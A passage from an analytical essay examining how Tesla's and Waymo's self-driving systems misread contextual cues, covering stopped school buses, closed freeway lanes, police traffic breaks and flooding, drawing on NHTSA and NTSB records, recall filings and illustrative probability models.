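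The low-visibility investigation concerns a different ability, knowing when you can't see. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which often precedes a recall, on 18 March 2026. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD gave no warning about glare, dust or similar conditions until immediately before the impact, and it had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. An update Tesla released after a fatal collision with a pedestrian would have affected only three of the nine crashes, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. NHTSA also thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

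An attentive driver who is dazzled by the sun slows down because something may be hidden in the glare. Kendall says that Wayve's car does the same in London fog. If so, it is a good sign that the car understands the risk, though a policy could also learn to slow down just by associating grey images with low speeds.

### Driverless Teslas near schools

NHTSA contacted Tesla about its taxi service within days of the launch, after online videos appeared to show one car in the wrong lane and another speeding (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos*, 2025). In September 2026 the agency began asking how Tesla had certified that the Cybercab meets federal standards. That inquiry concerns the car's missing controls, not how it drives.

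A third file is more relevant to whether the cars understand context. On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition claiming that Tesla's driverless cars speed through active school zones. The agency opened a review on 9 October and has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The petition is based on three videos from social media. Lambert suspects that the estimate of 1,000 vehicles counts cars that Tesla has registered in Texas, many of which may not be carrying passengers.

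If the claim is true, the cars may be missing the sign or misjudging whether the lower limit is in force. They may also detect the sign but speed anyway, because behaviour cloning copies human drivers, many of whom speed past schools. Testers could separate these causes by driving the same street with the zone's warning lights on and off and no children in sight. If a car slows only when the lights are on, it is using the cue. The zone is meant to have drivers already going slowly when a child appears, so slowing only after detecting a child is not enough.

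### Emergence, patching and proof

Nebot and Berrio Perez share Kendall's view that good behaviour emerges when an end-to-end policy learns from enough data. Their examples, which they say nobody programmed, include sensible responses to construction zones, emergency vehicles and odd behaviour by pedestrians. A network could have copied these responses from human drivers, as with creeping forward at blind turns. The examples show that a network can learn them without rules, which was in doubt ten years ago, but not whether it would respond properly to a fire engine parked outside a café.

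Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project before co-founding the driverless-lorry company Aurora, objects that developers of such systems face endless patching. They find a failure, add data, retrain, and then find another, without knowing how many are left. Joppa could be an example. The objection isn't decisive, because engineers also patch hand-written rules, and a network that learns from one junction may improve at many others. After a correction for Joppa, Tesla could check for this by testing the new version at junctions that have the same arrangement of lights but were not in the added data. Urmson's objection would be weaker if failures fell there too, and stronger if they fell only at Joppa.

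Christian Senger, who runs Volkswagen's autonomous-vehicle business, told Autocar that "regulators in Europe will not accept end-to-end AI" because a company can't prove how such a system really works. Volkswagen's own robotaxis use a system from the supplier Mobileye that combines learned and rule-based software, so Senger is also criticising a competitor's product. Kendall replies in the Sequoia Capital interview that hybrid systems often get "the worst of both worlds". He thinks it naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to be interpretable down to a single line of code, but says engineers now have good tools for studying what their networks do.

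Events have partly contradicted Senger's prediction. Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium have provisionally allowed Tesla's system, and an EU vote may come in December 2026, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*. But these approvals are for a system with a driver in charge, while Senger was talking about launching a service. His demand for proof is reasonable for a car with nobody at the wheel, but rules may not supply that proof. A rule against entering a junction on red is easy to verify, and it would stop a car whose network recognised the red light and planned to go anyway. It would not stop a car that mistook the light for green, and some drivers complained to NHTSA that FSD displayed the wrong signal. A coded speed limit would likewise help only partly near schools, and neither rule would help the car work out which lane an officer is waving at.

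### Supervised miles and crash records

Tesla's customers drive enormous distances with FSD, but a supervised mile measures the driver and the software together. Suppose the policy mishandles a cue in a fraction $p$ of encounters and the driver corrects it in a fraction $s$ of those cases. The rate of mistakes that anyone can see on the road is

$$p\,(1-s)$$

In a hypothetical example, one policy mishandles 1 encounter in 100, and its drivers catch half the errors. Another mishandles 1 in 20, but its drivers have learned to distrust it and catch nine-tenths. Both make one visible mistake in 200 encounters, though without the drivers the second would make five times as many as the first. Counting interventions is better but still rough, because people also take over when they're nervous or in a hurry, and nobody then finds out what the car would have done.

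Users' videos, such as those of the school buses, show only what somebody chose to post. Other tests are more independent, because the testers had no stake in Tesla's success. NHTSA cites test drives by MotorTrend, Business Insider and Forbes in its file on traffic violations. Dagens PS mentions tests in Belgium and Denmark in which the cars had trouble with speed limits and signs, and one car in Copenhagen drove onto a cycle path. But these were single drives on ordinary roads, where a tester can record that the car missed a sign but can't find out why.

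A crash may reveal little until investigators read the car's data. After a Tesla killed a 76-year-old woman in her family's home in Texas, Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported the National Transportation Safety Board's finding that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system. In New Jersey, a Tesla ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that Tesla's data show driver assistance was on. The headline says "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot", so it doesn't specify whether the car was using Full Self-Driving (FSD) or Autopilot, an older, simpler product. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed California freeway and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, but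 investigators had not confirmed this when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the crash.

Staged encounters on a closed track would provide evidence with far less driving. If a cue appears once every 10,000 miles, as assumed earlier, 200 encounters take two million miles of ordinary driving, with a supervisor correcting an unknown share of the mistakes. A tester could stage 200 in a few weeks, let the mistakes happen and vary one thing at a time. A policy that mishandles 1 encounter in 20 would be expected to fail ten times, and would have about a 1 in 28,000 chance of handling all 200 correctly.

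## Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's cars have no human driver to correct the mistake when one mishandles a cue, before anyone else notices. School buses in Austin, Texas, also carry cameras that film cars passing them illegally. Outsiders therefore know much more about how Waymo's cars treat stopped school buses than about how Tesla's do.

### Separate parts and a person to ask

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, one part of the company's fifth-generation driving system predicts what other road users intend to do. The system also assesses whether the car is blocking a priority vehicle, such as a public bus or a school bus, and moves the car if so. When Waymo changed its prediction method in August 2025, some cars began to drive off while a school bus was still showing its stop signals. The engineers responded by changing which of the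 system's aims takes precedence.

They could do this because Waymo's system is at least partly modular. In a plain end-to-end policy, a tendency to move out of a bus's way would be spread across the network's weights, so the developers would have to retrain the network or add a check outside it. The filing doesn't say which parts of Waymo's system are learned. The prediction part probably is, since the forecasting models that Roelofs and colleagues tested on Waymo's data were learned.

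Waymo's cars can also request remote assistance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, defines this as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. The car sends a question and receives an answer, but still does the driving itself. Staff can suggest a route too. After a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Michigan gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

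When a Waymo car passes a school bus, the cause may therefore be a prediction, the ranking of two aims, or a person's answer. This limits what the incidents can show about end-to-end policies. Tesla's network may have no separate feature for getting out of a bus's way, so a fault in Waymo's feature is not evidence that a Tesla would pass the bus. But any driving system can respond correctly to a cue and then stop responding too early, and any system that predicts other road users can misjudge what a bus is about to do.

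### Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and had extended its stop arm and its crossing control arm, a bar at the front that keeps children from walking too close to the bumper. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away along the bus's left side.

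*Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus partly blocked the driveway the car was leaving and that the car couldn't see the flashing lights or the stop sign. This is plausible for when the car stopped, since the stop arm is on the other side of the bus. It is less convincing for the rest of the manoeuvre, when the car crossed in front of the bus and passed the arm. Waymo didn't immediately say whether the car could see the children or the control arm. An attentive driver would have understood the situation without the lights, from the stopped school bus and the children climbing out.

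NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles. It had only one incident on file, but it thought earlier cases were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Atlanta's public schools had recorded six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since May, the latest on 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's school district reported 19 since the start of the school year. In one of the Austin cases, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo says nobody was injured.

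Waymo's engineers had meanwhile noticed that their cars were passing school buses more often, and in October they traced this to the new prediction method. They installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction.

The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it solved the problem. Waymo refused. The safety researcher Philip Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to suspend service if there is proof that its cars are breaking the law. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

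### Violations after the fix

Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Published figures differ mainly because they have different end dates and some count incidents while others count citations.

| Who counted what | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta schools, incidents | May to 11 November 2025 | 6 |
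| Waymo, citations it links to the recalled fault | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin district, incidents | Start of school year to late November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin district, citations | Start of school year to 1 December 2025 | 20 |
| Austin district, violations | Start of school year to mid-January 2026 | 24 |

The citation count for 1 December comes from the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*, which also gives an average of 1.5 violations a week in Austin up to 20 November. Allowing for holidays, there were about five weeks of school between 20 November and mid-January. At the old rate, the district would have expected seven or eight more violations in that time, but it recorded five. If the rate hadn't changed, there would still be about a one in four chance of five or fewer. The Austin figures therefore don't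 show that the November update helped, but they don't rule it out.

Another violation followed on 25 March, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB began investigating it. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether a recall solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the agency found most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

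That finding is hard to reconcile with the public counts. Reuters still gives 19 incidents for Austin and 6 for Atlanta, but those totals are from November 2025, and nearly all 25 incidents happened before the fix was complete. If NHTSA counted all of them, it must know of about as many later incidents, but the Austin totals and the March violation suggest there were about six. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the agency keeps its total confidential and that its summary lists only eight Austin citations.

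NHTSA may have left out some of the early cases, and it may have learned of later ones from Waymo. In December, it asked Waymo about every alleged case of a car passing a bus that was loading, unloading or preparing to do either, including a bus whose stop arm was just starting to move (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). A school district that relies on citations would miss some of these. So even if most of the known incidents came after the fix, the cars weren't necessarily passing buses more often than before, particularly as the later period was almost a year long and the earlier one only a few months.

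### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

The best-documented violation happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reconstructs it from video. A school bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of a wide street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

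An empty Waymo car was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed in the westbound lane next to the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the lane beside the Waymo. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and five of them had human drivers.

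The car's perception was at least partly working, since it stopped before anyone else did and the question it sent was about the right possibility. But the car could have stopped as a general precaution, or the software may send the same question whenever it detects a large yellow vehicle. Waymo's records would show the probability the software assigned to the signals being active.

The car apparently applied the right rule, which is to wait for a school bus with active signals, but it didn't determine whether this was one. The bus's cameras, at least, clearly showed the flashing lights and extended arms, which are designed to be unmistakable to drivers.

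The worker's answer was wrong, and the NTSB hasn't yet explained why. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combined two questions. A worker who saw a school bus but thought its lights were off would answer "No", and so would one who thought it was a public bus. Separate questions about the vehicle, the lights and the stop arms would have made a contradiction easier to spot. The four cars driving past may also have made the scene look like ordinary traffic.

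The decision to go was still the driving system's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car was 90 per cent sure the signals were active. Suppose also that workers wrongly answer "No" for 2 per cent of buses with active signals and correctly answer "No" for 98 per cent of other vehicles. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.02}{0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.98}\approx0.16$$

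Even if a very reliable worker answered "No", there would still be about a one in six chance that children were boarding, which is far too high for the car to drive on. It would be sensible to keep waiting or ask a second worker. If the two workers' mistakes were independent, a second "No" would reduce the probability to about 0.4 per cent. But two people looking at the same poor image could easily make the same mistake.

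If the car had estimated only a 20 per cent chance that the signals were active, a single "No" would have reduced that estimate to about 0.5 per cent. The main fault would then be the car's low initial estimate for a clear signal. Either way, the human error alone doesn't explain the violation. The worker's "No" was in effect permission to go, and a car should need stronger evidence to go than to stop, as with an officer's hand signals.

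### Why the cars kept doing it

In nearly all the detailed accounts, the car slowed or stopped for the bus and then left too soon. This is evidence against the simplest kind of missing concept, an inability to tell a school bus from a lorry. Waymo's diagnosis in the recall filing is closer to a badly weighted rule. While yielding to a school bus, the system sometimes determined that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and it prioritized moving out of the way over staying stopped.

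A new prediction method could cause this even if nobody changed the rule for school buses. As an invented example, suppose the system gives waiting 10 points when the bus's signals are active, and gives moving off 15 points times the probability that the car is in somebody's way. If the prediction part estimates that probability at 0.5, moving off gets 7.5 points and the car waits. If a new version of that part estimates it at 0.8 in the same scene, moving off gets 12 points and the car goes.

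Waymo says its fix stops the system from ranking the need to clear the way above the need to wait for the bus. In the example, no probability of being in the way could then outweigh active signals. This is a sensible correction, but it leaves a deeper mistake untouched. A driver who knows why a school bus has its stop arm out also knows that the bus isn't trying to get past. It is waiting for children, and it won't move until they are safe. If the system thought it was holding up the bus itself, its prediction ignored the plainest evidence of what the bus was going to do. Changing the priorities makes that wrong prediction harmless in this situation, without making it right. (The filing mentions other improvements around school buses, which may have addressed the prediction, but doesn't describe them.)

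The filing also says that driving past would only "result in an increased risk of collision relative to remaining stationary", because the car's sensors could still detect people and avoid them. This misses one reason the law requires drivers to stay stopped, which is that a child may run out from behind the bus, where no sensor can detect her.

The recalled fault can't explain every case. Atlanta's first incident was in May, but Waymo says the fault appeared only with the 20 August software release. In the Austin incident of 12 January, the car drove on after a worker gave it a wrong answer. The bus was on the other side of the road, so the Waymo was hardly in its way. Giving the bus's signals strict priority doesn't help once the system has accepted that no signals are active.

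The Atlanta bus, seen from the side, could reasonably be called an unusual input that the patch didn't cover. That description fits the 12 January scene poorly, because school buses stop with their lights flashing every school day, and this one did so in good light on an open street. Another violation two days later involved a bus of a different make on a special-needs route, but the NTSB hasn't said whether the make or the route mattered.

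Several faults therefore seem to cause the same visible mistake to recur. The system seems able to respond correctly to a stopped school bus, but it abandons that response too easily when a prediction or an answer contradicts it. The May 2026 crash at the junction where police were directing traffic followed the same pattern, though Waymo attributes it to a different cause.

Waymo's answers to NHTSA's questions could show whether this account is right. For each incident, the agency asked for video combined with the car's planned paths and its predictions for nearby road users, and for a brief explanation of the decision. It also asked what criteria the system and the remote staff use for passing a stopped bus. If the system repeatedly predicted that a bus with its stop arm out was about to pull away, it would lack knowledge of what school buses do. If the predictions were correct, the problem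 would be how the system used them.

### Better than human drivers?

When Waymo announced the recall on 5 December 2025, it claimed that its updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) quotes the claim, which included no figures. Waymo had finished installing the update only 14 weekdays earlier, including Thanksgiving. It may have based the claim on simulation or on the cars that received the update first. Waymo wrote in its recall filing that its safety board had reviewed how often human drivers improperly pass buses, but it didn't give the rates.

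Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Five of them passed the bus on 12 January, and some of the other security videos show people driving past buses alongside Waymo's cars, according to Education Week (2026). But the NTSB chose to investigate the 12 January incident because a Waymo was involved, so it can't serve as a fair comparison.

Citations per mile would be just as misleading. Waymo received 12 citations over seven weeks while driving two million miles a week, or about one per 1.2 million miles. But hardly any of those miles included a stopped school bus, and the fleet also drives at night and in cities whose buses may have no cameras. Education Week reports that the Los Angeles school district had no documented incidents, which could mean that the cars behaved better there or that nobody was recording.

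The comparison needs the number of times a car met a stopped bus, which NHTSA asked Waymo to state for every vehicle. A school district could make a rougher estimate from its own cameras. Let $v$ be Waymo's share of all recorded violations and $q$ its share of all cars that met a stopped bus. Waymo's violation rate divided by the human rate is then

$$\frac{v/q}{(1-v)/(1-q)}$$

Suppose the cameras record 1,000 violations, five of them by Waymo cars. If one in 500 of the cars that met a bus was a Waymo, Waymo's cars broke the law about 2.5 times as often as human drivers did. If it was one in 100, they broke it about half as often. The same five violations are consistent with either result, so neither a list of incidents nor the company's statement is enough to show whether Waymo's claim is true.

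Even a favourable ratio would be a low standard, because an attentive driver almost never passes a school bus with its stop arm out. Human drivers also mostly make mistakes independently, whereas a single software release put the same fault into Waymo's whole driverless fleet within weeks.

Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, which is better evidence of improvement. Excluding the summer holidays, that period includes roughly 20 weeks of school. If Austin alone had kept recording one violation a week and citing Waymo for each, 20 weeks without a citation would be practically impossible by chance. The cars have become much better, the district has issued fewer citations, or Waymo has kept its cars away from school buses. The company's claim is unconfirmed, and NHTSA's query may turn up incidents that never led to a citation.

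If the claim holds, the fault was fixable, though the November 2025 update wasn't enough. The engineers may have corrected how the system predicts a school bus, or they may have added a rule for each kind of mistake. Testers could find out which by repeating the Atlanta scene on a closed track with the flashing lights and stop arm hidden from the car, leaving only the children and the open door in view.

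## Waymo, closed freeway lanes and a police traffic break

The red lights and stop arm on a school bus signal drivers to stop. On a freeway, drivers often have to work out what to do from several cues at once, most of which mean something different elsewhere. Waymo's cars have repeatedly got this wrong since the company began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Waymo had expected freeways to be difficult. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes the company's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

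### How drivers know that a lane is closed

Signs usually warn of roadworks well in advance, and an arrow board (a panel with a large flashing arrow) shows which way to move. Then a slanting line of cones, called the taper, crosses the lane. Beyond it there may be workers, lorries and bright lamps. Other drivers' behaviour is also a cue, because they leave the lane early and nobody uses it after the taper.

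A driver can learn very little from a single cone. Suppose a taper takes 240 metres to cross a lane 3.6 metres wide, with a cone every 20 metres. Each cone then stands only 30 centimetres further across than the one before, so the slant becomes clear only over several cones. After the taper, the cones run parallel to the traffic, and drivers treat the row as a wall even though a car could fit through the gaps. But the same cones mark the edge of the open lane beside the closed one, so a car that avoided every lane with cones along it would have nowhere to go.

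### What a traffic break means

In a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights drive slowly in front of traffic, often weaving across the lanes, to hold back everyone behind them. This empties the road ahead long enough for someone to clear debris, for example.

No single cue in this scene means "stay behind". A patrol car flashing its lights on the shoulder is a reason to slow down or move over, and one doing so from behind is a reason to pull over. Drivers normally overtake slow vehicles if there is room, and an empty road ahead normally makes that safe, but in a traffic break the police are keeping the road empty on purpose. A driver who has never heard of traffic breaks can still work this out, because the police are covering every lane and nobody is passing them. The training data for a network trained by behaviour cloning will have contained a great deal of overtaking and very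 few traffic breaks.

### From Phoenix to Burlingame

Waymo gave its own chronology of the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form the company filled in and amended on 2 July. The autumn dates come from Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), and Rivers.

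| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the cars, which begin returning to freeways on 25 June |
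| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280; Waymo updates its software again |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways, and Waymo stops freeway rides in every market |
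| 19 November | Waymo recalls 4,488 cars |

The three cars near Burlingame are probably among the eight incidents up to 6 November. Press reports date Waymo's return to freeways to July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives 29 July as the date for Phoenix. Waymo may have first driven on freeways for a few weeks without paying passengers.

One passenger's account suggests that the spring closures were easy to recognise. Elliot Slade was riding along Highway 101 in May when his Waymo tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through a row of cones and sped up. Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life* quotes him as saying, "There were signs. There were lights. There were cones." A patrol car chased the Waymo, and he remembers officers shouting at it to stop. Although he was frightened and spoke about it afterwards,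 he had recognised from the back seat a closure that the car apparently missed.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the November incidents happened after an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo must now show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Rivers reports that, as of 30 November, Waymo's only remedy for the closed-lane recall was to keep its cars off freeways.

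### Two faults that look the same from outside

In the June recall form, Waymo gives two causes for the May incidents, joined by "and/or": "failing to recognize the construction zone" and "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Waymo doesn't say how many of the seven cars had each fault. For the Phoenix incidents, it mentions only that the cars did not recognise the closure signs.

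A simple model shows how the faults differ. Let $p$ be the probability that the car assigns to a lane being closed, $C$ the harm it expects from driving in a closed lane, and $H$ the harm it expects from staying behind whatever is in front of it. The car enters the lane if

$$p\,C<H$$

The lane really is closed. In the table, which uses invented numbers, $H$ is 10 when the obstacle is a stalled car and 6 when it is a slow lorry.

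| System | $p$ | $C$ | $pC$ | Behind a stalled car | Behind a slow lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | Stays | Stays |
| Poor recognition | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | Enters | Enters |
| Wrong priority | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | Enters | Stays |

Both faulty systems drive into the closure when they are behind a stalled car, so they look the same to a witness. A tester could tell them apart by replacing the stalled car with the lorry and leaving the cones in place.

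A system with poor recognition fails to recognize that the cones, the arrow and the empty lane together mean a closed lane. If a system recognizes the closure but has the wrong priority, it gives too little weight to the possibility that people may be working there on foot. Better cameras might improve recognition but would not correct the priority.

Entering a closure can occasionally be right. A driver about to hit a stalled car might swerve between the cones if she saw nobody there, but she would then brake because there could be workers further on. Waymo's cars could "enter and drive at speed", and the June remedy included slowing down when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. So a wrong priority in entering can't be the whole explanation. Either the cars did not detect that they were in a closure, or they did and the software did not slow them down enough.

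### Two incidents in two days

The incidents of 5 and 6 November give different answers to the four questions from the opening section.

| Question | Closure near Burlingame | Traffic break on Interstate 280 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the car respond to the cue? | Not enough to stay out | Only after patrol cars blocked its path |
| Does it ignore what merely accompanies the cue? | Unknown | Probably not, if the empty road drew it on |
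| Does its response change with context? | Unknown without a test beside an open lane | Apparently not in the way it should |
| Does the skill carry over to new situations? | No, since the June update was meant to cover closures | Unknown from one case |

The Burlingame incident is the stronger evidence about whether a fix for one situation carries over to another, because Waymo had already worked on the problem and every car had received the remedy by 29 June. Three cars made the same mistake, so a random glitch is unlikely. But Waymo has published nothing about what those cars detected.

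Freedom Bunker describes a video in which the car on Interstate 280 drives past stopped traffic and tries to get around the patrol cars, at one point with its turn signal on. Rivers reports that it briefly used the shoulder. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) says that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down. The Highway Patrol said that several officers had to block the car before it stayed back. As with the police tape in Phoenix, stopping for a vehicle directly in its path is not evidence that the car understood what the police wanted.

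The car probably treated the patrol cars as slow traffic and set out to overtake them. It may instead have recognised them as emergency vehicles and been trying to get out of their way, which is roughly what went wrong with the school buses. A closed-track test could separate these explanations by replacing the patrol cars with ordinary vans driving in the same pattern. If the car tried to pass the vans too, it would be overtaking whatever is slow. If it passed only the patrol cars, it would be reacting to the police, but in the wrong way, because a competent car should be less likely to pass patrol cars than vans.

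The June remedy also included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. On Interstate 280, the police were holding traffic to let someone clear debris. If the software detected no construction zone, the improvement would not have applied. Human drivers don't need to learn separately that the police have authority in construction zones and on open road.

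### Why the cars entered closed lanes again

The June remedy did not obviously reduce the number of incidents. Waymo reported 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, counting each Bay Area car as a separate incident, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But Waymo had kept some cars off freeways for part of the spring, freeway rides had spread to Austin in September, and the recalled fleet was 16 per cent larger by November, so the rate per closure could have risen or fallen.

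If a failure recurs after a fix, the system may have learned the old cases without learning what they had in common, or the new cases may have been unlike the old ones. The failure in May looks like a new variant of the one in April, since the Phoenix cars missed signs at a ramp and the Bay Area cars drove between cones beside their own lane. A human driver would take both the signs and the cones to mean that the road crew has closed that part of the road, but engineers could easily fix one failure without fixing the other.

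The November incidents are harder to describe as a new variant. Three cars again entered lanes that crews had marked with cones, three days after Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The wording suggests that the update mainly steered cars away from closures and did less to help them recognise one. According to The Straits Times, Waymo says the problem arises in unusual circumstances. Individual closures do vary a great deal, but lanes closed with cones are common on American freeways.

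Poor generalisation may not fully explain the autumn incidents. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall also covers the sixth. If most of the autumn incidents involved the newer cars, the June remedy may have worked on the cars it was designed for. The November count of incidents also starts on 1 October. If there were none between late June and that date, a later software release may have brought the fault back, much as the August 2025 release caused trouble around school buses.

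Waymo could test this by running the June and November software through all the recorded scenes in simulation. If the June software handles the May closures but fails in the November ones, Waymo would then need to find out how the closures differ. A missing arrow board or a row of fallen cones would confuse people too, and Waymo might be able to find out whether human drivers also strayed in by checking the closure's camera footage or asking its crew. If the closures differ only in the spacing of the cones or the colour of the lorries, the system has learned particular closures rather than closures in general.

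Some of the remedies don't require the car to recognise the situation. In June Waymo made operational changes to identify planned construction zones in advance, and it gave remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. Road agencies are also working to send construction data directly to vehicles, according to comments by Scott Moura, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, reported by Attack of the Fanboy. This is worth doing because a car warned of a closure ten miles ahead can take another route. But an agency can't give advance notice of a traffic break that police start because a ladder has just fallen off a lorry, and crews sometimes close a different lane from the one scheduled.

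### Waymo's reply and the human comparison

According to Potter, Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and emphasised that nobody was hurt in the encounters on Route 101. The company also claims that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, based on the newspaper's analysis of federal data.

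These claims can all be true while the cars remain poor at recognising closures. Waymo calculates its crash reductions over all its miles with riders and no driver, very few of which pass a closed freeway lane. The lack of collisions is reassuring, but there were only 11 entries. The chance of a collision at each entry could still be as high as about 24 per cent, using a 95 per cent confidence limit and treating the entries as independent. "Isolated" is also a doubtful description of seven cars in one region on one day.

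People drive into closed lanes too. As with the school buses, a fair comparison depends on the number of encounters, which Waymo's reply doesn't include. If Waymo's cars passed Bay Area closures, say, 1,000 times on 18 May, seven entries would be a rate of 0.7 per cent. If human drivers had the same rate, about 140 cars a night would drive in among the workers at a closure that 20,000 cars pass. Even if 18 May was ten times worse than a normal day, the normal rate would still mean 14 cars a night. Road crews could hardly work under those conditions, so Waymo's cars were very probably much worse at this than people, unless they passed far more closures than the example assumes.

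### Flooded streets and a power cut

A Waymo car also responded only partially to flooding. On 20 April 2026, the empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo describes the incident in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers a recall of 3,791 cars. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places it in San Antonio.

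Slowing down is right for a puddle, but if the water may be impassable, a driver should stop before reaching it. The car detected the water but did not respond to the possibility that it was impassable. According to Waymo's form, the fault occurs only on faster roads, where a car that stops risks being hit from behind. The software may have given that risk too much weight, as it did with other hazards near roadworks, though Waymo doesn't confirm this. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather limits and map changes to keep cars away from roads likely to flood. But in May, according to CBS News, the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

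CBS News also reports that Waymo cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. Human drivers know that traffic lights decide who goes first, so when the lights go dark they usually take turns, as they would at a junction with stop signs on every side. A car that keeps waiting for a green light will be stuck until the power returns. CBS News gives no cause for the shutdowns, so the cars may have failed to interpret the dark lights, or they may have been waiting for help from staff. Making the software more cautious everywhere would help in floods like the one in San Antonio, where the car kept going when it should have stopped, but it would cause more trouble in a power cut, when other traffic needs the cars to keep moving.

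## The child struck near a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who was running across the road towards her school in Santa Monica, California. The car had braked hard, and she had minor injuries. Waymo cites the collision as evidence that its cars react faster than people do. Critics reply that a careful driver would have been driving more slowly before she appeared.

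### A queue at drop-off time

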